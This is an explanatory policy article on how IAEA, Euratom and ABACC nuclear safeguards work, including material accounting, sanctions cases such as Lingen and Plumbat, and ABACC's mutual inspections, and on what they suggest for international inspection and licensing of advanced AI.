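# Euratom and ABACC as models for inspecting advanced AI

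## Nuclear safeguards, licences and the question for AI

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring used to verify that a country keeps its civil nuclear material out of weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a global body founded in 1957, does most of this work. Two regional bodies check nuclear material alongside it. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) began work in 1958, and the European Commission applies its safeguards directly to companies. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), founded in 1991.

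Euratom and ABACC may be more instructive models for inspecting advanced AI across borders than the IAEA, the obvious choice, because Euratom has powers over firms and ABACC has former rivals inspect each other's plants. Judging either model requires knowing what nuclear inspectors do, and most of their daily work is bookkeeping.

### What safeguards check

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, distinguishes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) from its other members. The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and each must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. According to *IAEA Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols*, a 2002 IAEA booklet, negotiations must begin by the day the state deposits its ratification and end within 18 months.

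"Comprehensive" means that the agreement covers all uranium, thorium and plutonium in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities, wherever the state controls them. The objective in the IAEA's 1971 model text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Safeguards are therefore meant to detect and deter diversion, but they do not physically prevent a government from taking its own plutonium.

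The five nuclear-weapon states are not required to accept such an agreement. Each has instead made a voluntary offer, under which it lists some civil facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The state may later withdraw material on agreed terms. The IAEA's finding for these five states is therefore limited. For 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, it concluded only that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. The United States and China, the two powers whose AI is at issue here, both belong to this group, so neither has experience of comprehensive inspection at home.

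Safeguards in a country with a comprehensive agreement work roughly as follows. The state declares the design of each plant, including its layout and how material moves through it. The plant is then divided into material balance areas, zones where someone can measure everything that enters or leaves and take inventory of what is inside. The operator keeps a ledger for each area, and the state reports any changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur.

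From time to time the operator stops to take a physical inventory, counting, weighing and sampling the material actually present. Inspectors come during the inventory or soon after it and check the operator's list by counting items, measuring the neutrons and gamma rays the material gives off, and sending samples to the IAEA's laboratories in Austria.

Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal on a container shows whether anybody has opened it, and a camera records movements in a storage area. If both are undisturbed, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. A broken seal proves very little on its own, because people sometimes break seals by accident, so inspectors respond by remeasuring the contents.

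The model agreement limits inspectors' access. On routine inspections, they may visit only agreed "strategic points" and consult the records. They normally give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week elsewhere, although the IAEA may make some routine visits unannounced. The agreement also caps routine inspection at 50 inspector-days a year for a power reactor and 450 for a plant holding around 100 kg of plutonium. If routine inspections and the state's explanations do not give the IAEA enough information to do its job, it can seek a special inspection, but it must consult the state first.

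### Half a kilogram of plutonium

All this recording and measuring comes together in one subtraction. In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA writes it as:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical stock at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". The expression in brackets is the book stock, the amount that should be there.

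If a plant starts the period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 48 kg, its book stock is 102 kg. If the operator then takes inventory and measures 101.5 kg, the material unaccounted for is 0.5 kg.

Whether that is worrying depends on two comparisons. One is with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These are planning figures that allow for losses in manufacture, so they differ from critical masses. Half a kilogram of plutonium is one sixteenth of a significant quantity.

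The other comparison is with measurement error. At a facility that handles sealed items, such as the fuel assemblies of most reactors, the balance should be exactly zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. The IAEA expects a non-zero balance at a plant that handles material in bulk, such as powders and solutions, because scales and assays are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipework. It publishes the uncertainty it considers achievable under normal operation, which, as a relative standard deviation, is 0.5% for plutonium fabrication and 1% for plutonium reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel.

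As a rough illustration, applying the fabrication figure to the 102 kg on the books gives a standard deviation of 0.51 kg, about the size of the missing half kilogram. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant that had diverted no material would show a discrepancy at least this large, up or down, in about one period out of three.

Measurement error grows with the amount of plutonium a plant handles. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg in a year with a measurement error of 1%, one standard deviation is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. For an inspector to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with false alarms in 5% of periods with no loss, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations. At 1% error, an inspector can detect a loss of 8 kg that reliably only if the material balance covers about 240 kg or less, so a large plant could lose enough plutonium for a bomb within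 its measurement error.

Inspectors have several ways to fight this. They can draw smaller balance areas, close the books more often, and lean harder on seals and cameras. They can also add up the unexplained differences over successive periods, since random errors tend to cancel while a steady theft does not. Sixteen consecutive losses of 0.5 kg make 8 kg. (A badly calibrated scale also produces a steady drift, which is one reason the IAEA checks the operator's instruments as well as the plutonium.)

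The IAEA estimates that plutonium metal could be made into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, compared with one to three months for plutonium in used fuel. An annual stocktake could find metal missing months after it had been made into components, so inspectors also make interim checks.

A more basic weakness is that a material balance tests only declared material. Iraq ran a clandestine weapons programme while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The discovery of that programme, along with later events in North Korea, led the IAEA to look for undeclared activity as well. In 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. As of the IAEA's 2002 booklet, each state still had to agree before such a protocol could enter into force there.

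### Four possible inspectors

The operator, the state or regional authority and the IAEA are all supposed to use the same arithmetic to test the same material balance against its estimated error. They differ in what they can see, what they can compel and who will believe their findings. There is no record of how many cheats each has caught, so the comparison below rests on their powers and incentives.

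**The plant's own state** has the most access. It can station people on site, demand any document and send in the police, so it is well placed to catch a careless operator or a thief on the staff. But it can't be relied on to check its own compliance with the treaty, because the government is the party that made the promise. A government is ideally placed to organise some of the concealment methods the IAEA lists, such as falsifying records, using dummy fuel assemblies, or borrowing material from a second plant for the duration of an inspection. The model agreement reflects this concern by requiring the IAEA, in deciding how hard to inspect, to consider how far plant operators are independent of the state's accounting system.

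**A regional authority** is further removed than a national regulator but keeps some of a state's enforcement power. The seven countries that joined the agreement in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany…* (1973) had already given common European institutions powers that can take effect directly in national law, and Euratom had its own safeguards inspectors and sanctions. Such a body keeps accounts for the whole region, so when plutonium moves from one member to another it can compare the records at both ends. It cannot see what happens outside the region. Outsiders may also suspect it of being lenient with its members, and under the same agreement the IAEA makes its own measurements.

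**A rival state** has the strongest motive to inspect carefully, because its security suffers if the other side cheats. If it runs similar plants, its engineers also know how they would cheat. ABACC is the working example. But the host has good reason to show a rival as little as possible, since an inspector who understands a process can learn the design and report it back home. Third countries may also distrust the rival's findings. They may take an accusation for propaganda, and may doubt a finding of compliance if the two rivals share an interest in hiding information from everyone else.

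**An international agency**, by contrast, has a broad view but shallow access. It can match one country's exports against another's imports, and it reports to governments that have no part in the dispute, so its conclusions are more widely accepted. But under the agreement in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the state may reject individual inspectors, escort the others, and require the IAEA to read especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state can also request a special balance area around a commercially sensitive process step, so that the accounting relies only on what goes into the step and what comes out.

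That last device shows that inspection and secrecy can coexist up to a point. It works because plutonium has mass, so inspectors can weigh it. It is less clear whether AI has anything as convenient to measure, though chips might serve.

### Inspection is not permission

The inspectors described so far establish facts. As inspectors, they do not decide whether a plant may operate, which is a matter for licensing. Licensing requires someone to get permission before doing something, and the licensing authority can refuse that permission, attach conditions to it or later withdraw it.

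National regulators hold this power over nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors in the United States, and the Nuclear Regulatory Authority licenses them in Argentina. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member country to run a licensing system and to forbid operation without a licence. Euratom's safeguards inspectors, ABACC and the IAEA do not license plants.

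The IAEA's rules leave the decision to build a nuclear facility to the state. Since 1992, the IAEA has asked states for design information as soon as they have decided to build a facility or authorise its construction. Under safeguards rules from the 1960s, which still govern some agreements and which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* also reprints, the IAEA reviews a plant's design only to make sure that safeguards will work there. The same rules bar it from asking a state to stop building or running a plant without an explicit decision by its Board of Governors.

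The later model agreement places similarly tight limits on inspectors. They may not operate equipment or give orders to staff. A state must notify the IAEA before it exports more than about a kilogram of plutonium, and the IAEA may inspect the shipment but not delay it.

If a state's nuclear material accounts look wrong, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which can call on the state to take urgent steps and can report it to the United Nations Security Council. This puts serious pressure on the government, but the IAEA cannot revoke the permit of the company that runs the plant. Euratom can penalise a company that breaks its safeguards rules, which makes it more like a regulator, but penalising a company for misreporting plutonium is very different from deciding whether a reactor should exist.

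Mutual inspection, in which each side's nationals inspect the other side's facilities, might let the United States and China check whether each other's data centres are being used as their owners declared. It would not settle which companies may train a powerful system, or what tests a system must pass before release. Under ABACC, the rivals Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities, and Euratom has real power over firms across its region, but both leave the licensing of plants to national regulators. A common licence for AI would therefore be an addition to the nuclear model, and both governments would have to agree to be bound by it. Could inspection between two AI powers grow into a regime that licenses several developers under common rules?

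## Euratom's powers over nuclear companies

IAEA inspectors get access to a nuclear plant through an agreement with the government, while Euratom's rules apply directly to the company that runs the plant. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded Euratom by treaty in 1957, partly to share the high cost of investing in nuclear energy, according to *BREXATOM*, a study of Britain's exit from Euratom (Sudakovova, 2019). The European Commission now acts as Euratom's inspectorate and also has powers over AI models under a separate law.

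Euratom is what lawyers call a supranational body. A fuel plant in Germany must report its uranium to the European Commission whether or not the German government wants it to, and no national parliament has to pass a law first. The Commission gets these powers from the nine articles of Chapter VII of the Euratom Treaty.

### The test is the declared use

Article 77 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". The Commission must also check that holders respect any conditions that supplier countries attach to material from abroad, such as limits on how buyers may use uranium. Operators give such material a code, which stays with it throughout the accounts.

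Euratom checks whether companies use nuclear material as they declared, while the IAEA checks whether it has been diverted to weapons. Suppose a company declares uranium as fuel for a research reactor, then uses it in another civil experiment without telling anybody. The company has failed Euratom's test, but the IAEA has no diversion to weapons to report because the uranium is still in peaceful use.

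Military use of nuclear material can be lawful under the Euratom treaty. Article 84 forbids the Commission to discriminate according to the material's intended use. It also excludes material for defence from safeguards while it is being specially processed for that purpose, and afterwards if it is in a military establishment. These rules let Euratom inspect civil material in France, a nuclear-weapon state, as it did in Britain from 1973 until Britain left Euratom.

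France has a nuclear weapons programme but still accepts outside inspections of its civil nuclear material. Euratom's rules do not apply to plants or material that France has assigned to defence. Some French plants handle both civil and military material, or switch between them. For these plants, the Commission and France agree on procedures that let inspectors follow the civil part. France can withhold some design information about mixed plants for national security. The United States and China would surely want a similar exclusion for military AI. The weakness of this arrangement is that the inspected government helps decide what inspectors can see.

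### What a company must declare

The rules now in force are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). It replaced Regulation 302/2005 on 6 July 2025, and the main deadlines for a large plant are these:

| What the operator sends to the Commission | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Preliminary description of a new plant | As soon as the main design options are settled |
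| Full technical description | 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives |
| Plan for a physical inventory | 40 days before it |
| Changes in inventory | Every month, within 15 days of the month's end |
| Material balance and list of stock | Within 30 days of a physical inventory |
| Notice of a larger export | 8 working days before packing |
| Report of a possible loss | As soon as the operator becomes aware of it |

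A plant must send the monthly report even if nothing has moved. It normally takes a physical inventory every calendar year, and never more than 14 months after the last one.

"Larger" in the table means more than one effective kilogram, a unit that weights material roughly by its usefulness for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of uranium at 4% counts as 1.6 effective kilograms.

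The Commission uses the technical description to write a set of "particular safeguard provisions" for each large plant, after consulting the operator and the national government. The provisions set the material balance areas, the points at which the operator measures material, and the use of seals and cameras. The Commission issues them as a decision addressed to the company, so a company that breaks them breaks European law.

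Article 78 gives the Commission a power that comes close to licensing. A company needs the Commission's approval for the techniques it uses to process irradiated material chemically, so far as safeguards require it. The Commission would presumably refuse approval for a reprocessing plant's techniques if nobody could measure the flow of nuclear material through the plant. But it can't use this power to decide whether the plant is safe or whether a country should have one.

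In 2016 Euratom had more than 130 inspectors, who carried out 1,167 on-site inspections, almost 10% of them unannounced. They monitored around 700 installations and more than 1,500 small holders of nuclear material. There were only about nine inspections per inspector that year, but a physical inventory at a large plant takes a long time, and staff also have to check thousands of accounting declarations at headquarters. Britain was still a member then, so the numbers may be lower today.

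Updating the rules is slow. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) cites an evaluation finished in 2022 that found Regulation 302/2005 had worked but was gradually losing effectiveness, mostly because technology had changed. The Commission proposed a replacement in December 2023 and adopted it in May 2025, after the member governments had approved the draft in the Council (European Commission, 2025). Operators still use the old accounting forms because the new ones apply only from 16 October 2028. The Council of the EU expected the 2005 guidelines to remain in use until the Commission updated them. Six years from evaluation to full application may be tolerable for uranium accounting, but it would be far too long for rules on AI.

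### Getting in, and punishing a breach

Article 81 gives inspectors access "at all times" to all places, data and people dealing with safeguarded material, as far as the inspection requires. The Commission must consult a government before an inspector's first visit to its territory, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. The government may send an official along, but the official must not delay the inspector.

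Many national regulators accompany the inspectors. *Safeguards-Related Activities in Slovenia since 2000*, by Češarek of the Slovenian nuclear regulator, reports that the regulator had attended more than 82% of international inspections since 2008, including those Euratom made without the IAEA.

If a company refuses entry, the Commission applies to the President of the Court of Justice of the European Union for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The member state's authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in, so the Commission relies on national police to enforce the order.

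For a company that breaks the rules, Article 83 lists four sanctions, from the mildest to the harshest:

1. a warning
2. the loss of subsidies, technical help or other special benefits
3. up to four months under administrators whom the Commission and the national government choose together
4. the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material

The sanctions do not include a fine. The third gives outsiders authority over the company's staff, and the fourth would shut down most nuclear businesses. A company can appeal to the Court, and the appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement.

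Under Article 82, the Commission may also direct a member state to end an infringement by a set date, and may take the state directly to the Court if it does not comply.

### Lingen: 147 kilograms in the wrong containers

Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF) made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-western Germany. On 8 May 1990 somebody there removed a box of uranium pellets from a pallet of containers and left the pallet outside, near the store for empty ones. It still held three boxes containing about 147 kg of low-enriched uranium material.

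Three days later another employee was preparing a shipment of 72 empty containers for ANF's parent company in Richland, in the United States. He noticed the radioactivity labels on the forgotten pallet, assumed its containers were empty, and relabelled them as empty. The uranium went by lorry to Luxembourg airport and by cargo plane to Seattle. Staff at Richland found it on 15 May during a routine radiation check, and ANF told the Commission the next day.

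The uranium came to less than 0.2 effective kilograms by the formula above, far below the general threshold for giving notice of an export. ANF was still in breach, because the particular provisions the Commission wrote for its plant in 1985 required notice of smaller exports too. ANF had also failed to record the change in its inventory.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) accepted that nobody had intended to divert anything. A full stocktake had found a discrepancy of only about 0.1% of the plant's stock. But the Commission blamed a series of careless acts and the lack of any back-up check, and considered a warning too mild. So it put the company under administration for four months, for safeguards matters only. The administrators could see every document, enter every office and give any instruction to managers or staff. They had to check the company's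 internal rules, change them if necessary and supervise their use.

Germany had to agree on the choice of administrators. It did so in a letter of 15 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990), and the administrators started work on 21 August.

ANF appealed in October, arguing that it had already tightened its procedures, partly on the orders of the state government of Lower Saxony, and that the Commission could simply have sent inspectors. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) noted that the plant had received more than 350 consignments since 1979 and had returned the empty containers each time without such a mistake. But the Court held it against ANF that the company had learned of the missing uranium from somebody else. On 7 December it ordered immediate enforcement, two weeks before the administration was due to end. By then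 ANF had said that it did not oppose the administration lasting the full four months. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (1993) dealt with the appeal itself, including a plea that the sanction was disproportionate, more than two years later.

Lingen is good evidence that the Commission can intervene in a company's management over a safeguards breach. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a company or government resisted, because the company reported itself, the German government cooperated, and nobody disputed the facts. It is also little evidence of how well Euratom's inspectors detect breaches, because an American radiation check found the uranium.

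### Sellafield and the routine cases

The Commission went no further than the first sanction at Sellafield, the large British nuclear site that included the THORP reprocessing plant. On 15 February 2006 it gave the operator, British Nuclear Group Sellafield, a formal warning (European Commission press release, 2006). The published extract of the decision (European Commission, 2006) covers only whether the site's accounting and reporting were adequate, and contains no finding that anyone had lost or diverted material.

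The company had four months to address the Commission's concerns and then six months to prove that the measures worked, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*. The warning lasted much longer, until the Commission repealed it on 3 August 2009, according to the Polish text of its official notice, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010).

The trade publication edie reported that inspectors had found nearly 30 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield in February 2005, though this had not directly prompted the warning. Thirty kilograms is almost four significant quantities, but it is also one standard deviation for a balance that covers 3,000 kg of plutonium at 1% measurement error. One therefore can't tell from the amount alone whether plutonium was stolen or measured imprecisely. This gives an inspectorate good reason to punish poor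 accounting without waiting for proof that material is missing.

The Commission had earlier confronted the British government itself over B30, a concrete pond at Sellafield that held radioactive waste under water. It ordered Britain to provide a plan, and the energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, dismissed the reply as a draft with no clear timetable or funding. The Irish Times' *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield* reported her decision to sue. She complained that Britain had honoured none of the commitments it had made since 2000. This suggests that even a supranational regulator can wait years for a reluctant government to clean up its own plant.

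Most of the other known cases are about bookkeeping. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) dealt with deficient accounts at Dounreay, a British government nuclear site in Scotland. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 December 1997* (1997) concerned a Spanish fuel plant that routinely returned its emptied drums to an American supplier. Six drums at the plant held, among other things, about 66 kg of uranium enriched to 3.95%. The case resembles the one at Lingen, which suggests that punishing one plant had not led the whole industry to check its emptied containers. In 2021 the Commission warned a Portuguese research centre that had no reliable system for reporting its full inventory, and gave it three months to describe its corrective measures.

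The rules also apply to people who hardly know they are handling nuclear material. Jenson Tungsten, a British engineering firm, moved into premises where earlier occupiers had machined depleted uranium, and became responsible for the shavings they left behind. The European Commission found that the firm had failed to meet essential safeguards requirements between 1992 and 1995. Češarek thinks it a bit odd to count every gram of depleted uranium in shielding containers when armies have scattered it over battlefields. The 2025 regulation partly addresses such complaints with lighter reporting for small holders. An AI regime with a low threshold for reporting chips would have the same problem.

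### Plumbat: a false declaration

Deliberate deception is much harder to deal with than careless record-keeping. In 1968 a freighter, the *Scheersberg A*, left Antwerp with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate. A small West German company had bought it, ostensibly for processing by a firm in Italy, and the drums were labelled "Plumbat", which suggests lead. The cargo never reached Italy. The loss became public only in 1977, and journalists who investigated it concluded that Israel had arranged the purchase and taken the uranium at sea. The evidence for Israel's role comes largely from these journalists and former officials, but the disappearance itself is not in serious doubt.

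The sale passed Euratom's test because the declared use was civil and the declared destination was inside the Community. A system that relies on users' declarations is vulnerable to false ones, which the inspectorate has to detect. In this case, the material was gone before it did.

The European Commission's 2025 regulation would make the trick harder today. The receiving plant must already have declared its design, carriers must exchange signed receipts, and brokers must keep their records for five years. The Commission can also compare what one plant reports shipping with what another reports receiving.

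Even so, a shipment from Belgium to Italy needs no advance notice, because it neither leaves the Community nor goes to or from a nuclear-weapon state. The operator could send it on the first day of a month and report it on the 15th day of the next, about six weeks later. In that time, a ship could cross the Mediterranean many times. If the buyer was complicit, it could also report a false receipt and hope that no inspector came to check.

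The sanctions would be of little help afterwards. Placing a company under administration works when it is a company like ANF, which had a factory, around 200 employees and good reason to stay in business. A front company has little to administer, and the Commission can't withdraw uranium that the company no longer has. The sanctions would also be of little help against an AI developer that had already copied its model to a server abroad.

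### What Britain had to rebuild

Euratom has exclusive competence over safeguards in the EU, so member states do not need a complete inspectorate of their own. Britain did not have one when it gave notice on 29 March 2017 that it was leaving the EU and Euratom. It had run a nuclear programme since the 1940s and had its own weapons, but Euratom had applied safeguards at its civil sites for more than four decades.

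Sudakovova describes the work Britain still had to do in early 2019. It needed a new computer system to track nuclear material, which was to run alongside Euratom's by the end of 2018 and replace it in March 2019. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which already regulated British nuclear plants, had to recruit and train more safeguards inspectors. Britain also needed a new agreement with the IAEA, because Euratom was a party to the existing one, and new cooperation agreements with other countries.

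Euratom owned safeguards equipment at British sites. The draft withdrawal agreement of November 2018 transferred it to Britain at the end of a transition period and set a formula for what Britain would reimburse, in addition to the cost of the new staff and software.

The draft also required Britain's own system to offer "equivalent effectiveness and coverage" to Euratom's. This was a demanding target for a new inspectorate, and higher than the NPT sets for a nuclear-weapon state. The transition lasted until the end of 2020, which gave the new system 21 months more than originally planned before it had to work alone.

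Britain's exit was orderly, and both Euratom and the IAEA helped. A member that left in anger could withdraw its inspectors and keep the equipment, and its partners would lose sight of what its plants were doing when they most wanted to know. Silke Goldberg, a lawyer whom Sudakovova cites, thought the decision to leave Euratom was primarily political and reflected the government's reluctance to accept the jurisdiction of a non-British institution. Euratom's powers over companies depend on that jurisdiction, because the Court orders companies that refuse inspectors to admit them and orders contested sanctions enforced. The United States and China share no court that could do this.

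## How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil let each other's engineers inspect their nuclear facilities under a treaty that the two governments signed in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. The treaty, which safeguards officials call the Bilateral Agreement, came into force that December after both parliaments approved it. The two countries have no common court that can order a nuclear company to admit inspectors.

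Both countries must use their nuclear material and plants only for peaceful purposes. Neither may test, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or let anyone else keep them on its soil, according to NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation. Each government must also stop anybody on its territory from doing these things, so it could break the treaty by ignoring a private bomb project. The ban also covers nuclear explosives meant for peaceful uses, such as digging canals, for as long as there is no technical way to tell them from weapons.

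To check these promises, the treaty set up the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (SCCC), a set of accounting and inspection rules that apply equally to any company or laboratory handling nuclear material in either country. It also created ABACC to apply them. ABACC is a legal person, separate from both governments, so it can go to court and sign agreements in its own name. Its agreement with Brazil, where it has its headquarters, sets out its obligations, privileges and immunities (Câmara dos Deputados, *Acordo entre o Governo da República Federativa do Brasil e a Agência*, 1994).

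The basic rules of the SCCC are in an annex to the treaty, so changing them requires amending the treaty. The detailed procedures are in a separate document that ABACC's governing commission can update (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021, *30 years of ABACC*). Each plant has a manual that applies these procedures to its equipment and material.

Under the original plan, Brazil's nuclear energy commission would inspect Argentina and Argentina's would inspect Brazil, with no separate agency. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian who helped draft the SCCC in 1990, described this plan in a talk transcribed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. In January 1991, six months before they signed the treaty, the two countries exchanged lists of their plants and stocks and started a provisional version of these inspections.

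Under the treaty, an Argentine inspector's notes on a Brazilian plant go to a joint office with equal numbers of Argentines and Brazilians. If the national commissions had gone on inspecting each other directly, the notes would presumably have gone to the Argentine government. Any complaint now comes from a body both countries belong to, so it is harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda.

The agreement is stricter than Euratom's treaty in one respect, because it has no exclusion for defence. Marzo stressed in his talk that "exclusively peaceful" still leaves room for military nuclear work, as long as it has nothing to do with explosives, and that ABACC inspects all of it. One of Brazil's centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, is on a navy base. Inspectors turn up there unannounced, among officers with a chain of command and other secrets to protect, and Marzo admitted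 that this caused many practical difficulties. (Later disputes over centrifuges and submarine fuel grew out of this overlap.)

### Six Argentines, six Brazilians and a list of borrowed engineers

A four-member commission governs ABACC, with two members from each country. In 2022, each country was represented by one person from its foreign ministry and one from its national nuclear authority, according to *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022). The commission supervises a secretariat, which does the daily work.

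The secretariat has six Argentine and six Brazilian officers, plus eleven support staff, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The senior Argentine and the senior Brazilian swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year. Planning, operations, accounting and technical support each have one officer from each country, so neither nationality handles any part of the work alone.

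The two countries pay equal shares of ABACC's budget, which Dunlap put at about $5 million a year. The IAEA's regular safeguards budget, which has to cover nearly all the world's countries, is around €150 million, according to Marzo (2025) in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*. ABACC keeps its costs down partly by having no laboratory of its own and no permanent inspectors.

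ABACC's inspectors are on loan from each country's nuclear industry and safeguards authority. Each government nominates people, the commission approves a list, and the secretariat calls inspectors from it as needed. At the end of 2024 the list had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines, and the secretariat had called on 27 of the Brazilians and 28 of the Argentines that year.

During a mission, an inspector works for the secretariat. ABACC pays for the inspector's time, and the inspector sends the report to the secretariat rather than to their government or usual employer. An Argentine reactor engineer therefore answers, while inspecting a Brazilian plant, to an office in Rio de Janeiro where half the officers are Brazilian.

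ABACC's inspectors return to their regular jobs after an inspection. In 2024, the 55 people called on to inspect spent a total of about 1,200 days on ABACC's work, including preparation and writing up, or about 22 days each. For the rest of the year, their pay and promotion depended on employers at home, some of which run plants that ABACC inspects.

Marzo describes ABACC as independent of the two governments, which seems fair for the people who write the technical findings. But the commission above the secretariat consists of government officials, some from the authorities that have to answer ABACC's questions.

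### A stocktake at Resende

A factory in Resende, about 160 km from Rio de Janeiro, makes reactor fuel. An annual inventory check there would go roughly as follows.

The SCCC sets requirements for the factory's ledgers and measuring instruments. The operator sends its figures to Brazil's nuclear safety authority, which passes them to ABACC, whereas operators in Euratom countries report directly to Euratom. Marzo thought the South American arrangement complicated because it has four levels (the operator, the national authority, ABACC and the IAEA), and each has to deal with the next. But because of it, both countries keep their own safeguards staff, while Britain had to rebuild its own when it left Euratom.

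The national authority reports changes in the stock to ABACC, typically every month, along with the results of each stocktake. ABACC's accounting officers use these reports to prepare working papers that list the stock at the last inspection, the changes since then and the stock to check this time.

The secretariat then picks the inspectors, who must be Argentine because the factory is Brazilian. Marzo said that ABACC tried to send pairs, one person who knew safeguards and one who designed or ran that kind of plant. The safeguards specialist focuses on the records and measurements, while the fuel engineer is better at noticing undeclared changes to the plant. Two ABACC directors told Dunlap that this was an advantage over the IAEA, whose inspectors may not know a technology in detail. It also means that the inspector who understands the plant best works in the same industry in Argentina.

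The two inspectors first go to ABACC's headquarters, where staff tell them what the factory is currently doing and whether any discrepancy from an earlier visit is still unresolved. The inspectors decide what to measure, then collect their seals, sample flasks and instruments.

At the factory, the inspectors compare the ledger with the reports Brazil sent, test the operator's instruments, and check the stock, seals and cameras as usual.

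The inspectors can't measure everything, so they work from a sampling plan. Suppose the factory has 200 drums and ten of them hold less uranium than labeled. If the inspectors measure 50 drums chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of detecting at least one of the ten, assuming that measuring a drum would reveal the shortfall. The calculation fails if the operator can guess which drums the inspectors will choose, or gets to suggest some that are easy to reach.

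Some uranium goes into flasks for analysis. ABACC uses existing laboratories in both countries, so a Brazilian sample might go to Argentina.

Back at headquarters, the inspectors write a report in which they must judge whether their checks were good enough, state which discrepancies remain and recommend what to do about them. Marzo said ABACC did not want "robot inspectors" who only filled in forms. The report needs to be detailed because different people may make the next visit. The secretariat then does its own evaluation, which includes the material balance and any difference between what one plant shipped and another received. It tells Brazil's authority its conclusions.

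### When the figures do not match

If two drums are lighter than recorded in the ledger, ABACC follows up at once, with an urgency that depends on the type and amount of material and the sensitivity of the plant. Most such differences presumably result from typing errors or badly calibrated scales. Like the IAEA, ABACC can also carry out a special inspection to get access to additional information or places.

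A discrepancy that nobody can explain may become an "anomaly", which the secretariat must report to the commission. The commission informs the country concerned. If that country has broken its commitments, the commission informs both countries, and the offender must correct the breach.

ABACC cannot sanction companies as Euratom can, so it relies on the Brazilian authorities to deal with a Brazilian factory that breaks the rules. Its commission is also poorly placed to rule on violations. Each country has two members, so neither can outvote the other, and the two Brazilians could probably hold up a finding against Brazil.

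If inspections found evidence that Brazil had broken the agreement, Brazil could hardly keep it from Argentina. Argentine inspectors would have collected it, Argentine officers in the secretariat would have evaluated it, and the commission's two Argentine members would have read about it. Seeing that evidence may matter more to a country worried about its neighbour than a formal verdict.

If one country seriously breaches the treaty, the other may end the agreement or suspend all or part of it, and must notify the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. Neither country has ever done so. If Argentina did this in response to a Brazilian breach, it would lose ABACC's access to Brazilian plants just when it had most reason to want it. The threat is probably more useful than carrying it out would be, because other governments would want to know why the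 agreement had collapsed.

### 112 inspections in a year

ABACC's figures for 2024, by the country in which the work took place, are as follows.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Checks of a physical inventory | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
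| Inspector-days on site | 156 | 387 | 543 |

The three kinds of inspection add up to 112. ABACC's website lists 119 inspections, 75 facilities and 98 inspectors for 2025, but not the number of inspector-days.

ABACC made more visits to Argentina but spent far more time in Brazil. Many of the Argentine sites are small, and 28 of the 50 are laboratories, stores and similar sites. In Brazil, inspectors had to be at the Angra 2 power station almost continuously while it moved used fuel into dry storage between April and September 2024, which made the country's total inspection time unusually high that year.

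ABACC relies partly on equipment to monitor nuclear material. In 2024 its inspectors attached 1,265 seals and made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments, and ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries' plants. At four power stations, monitoring equipment signals to headquarters that it is still working, so technicians can repair some faults before anyone loses track of the material.

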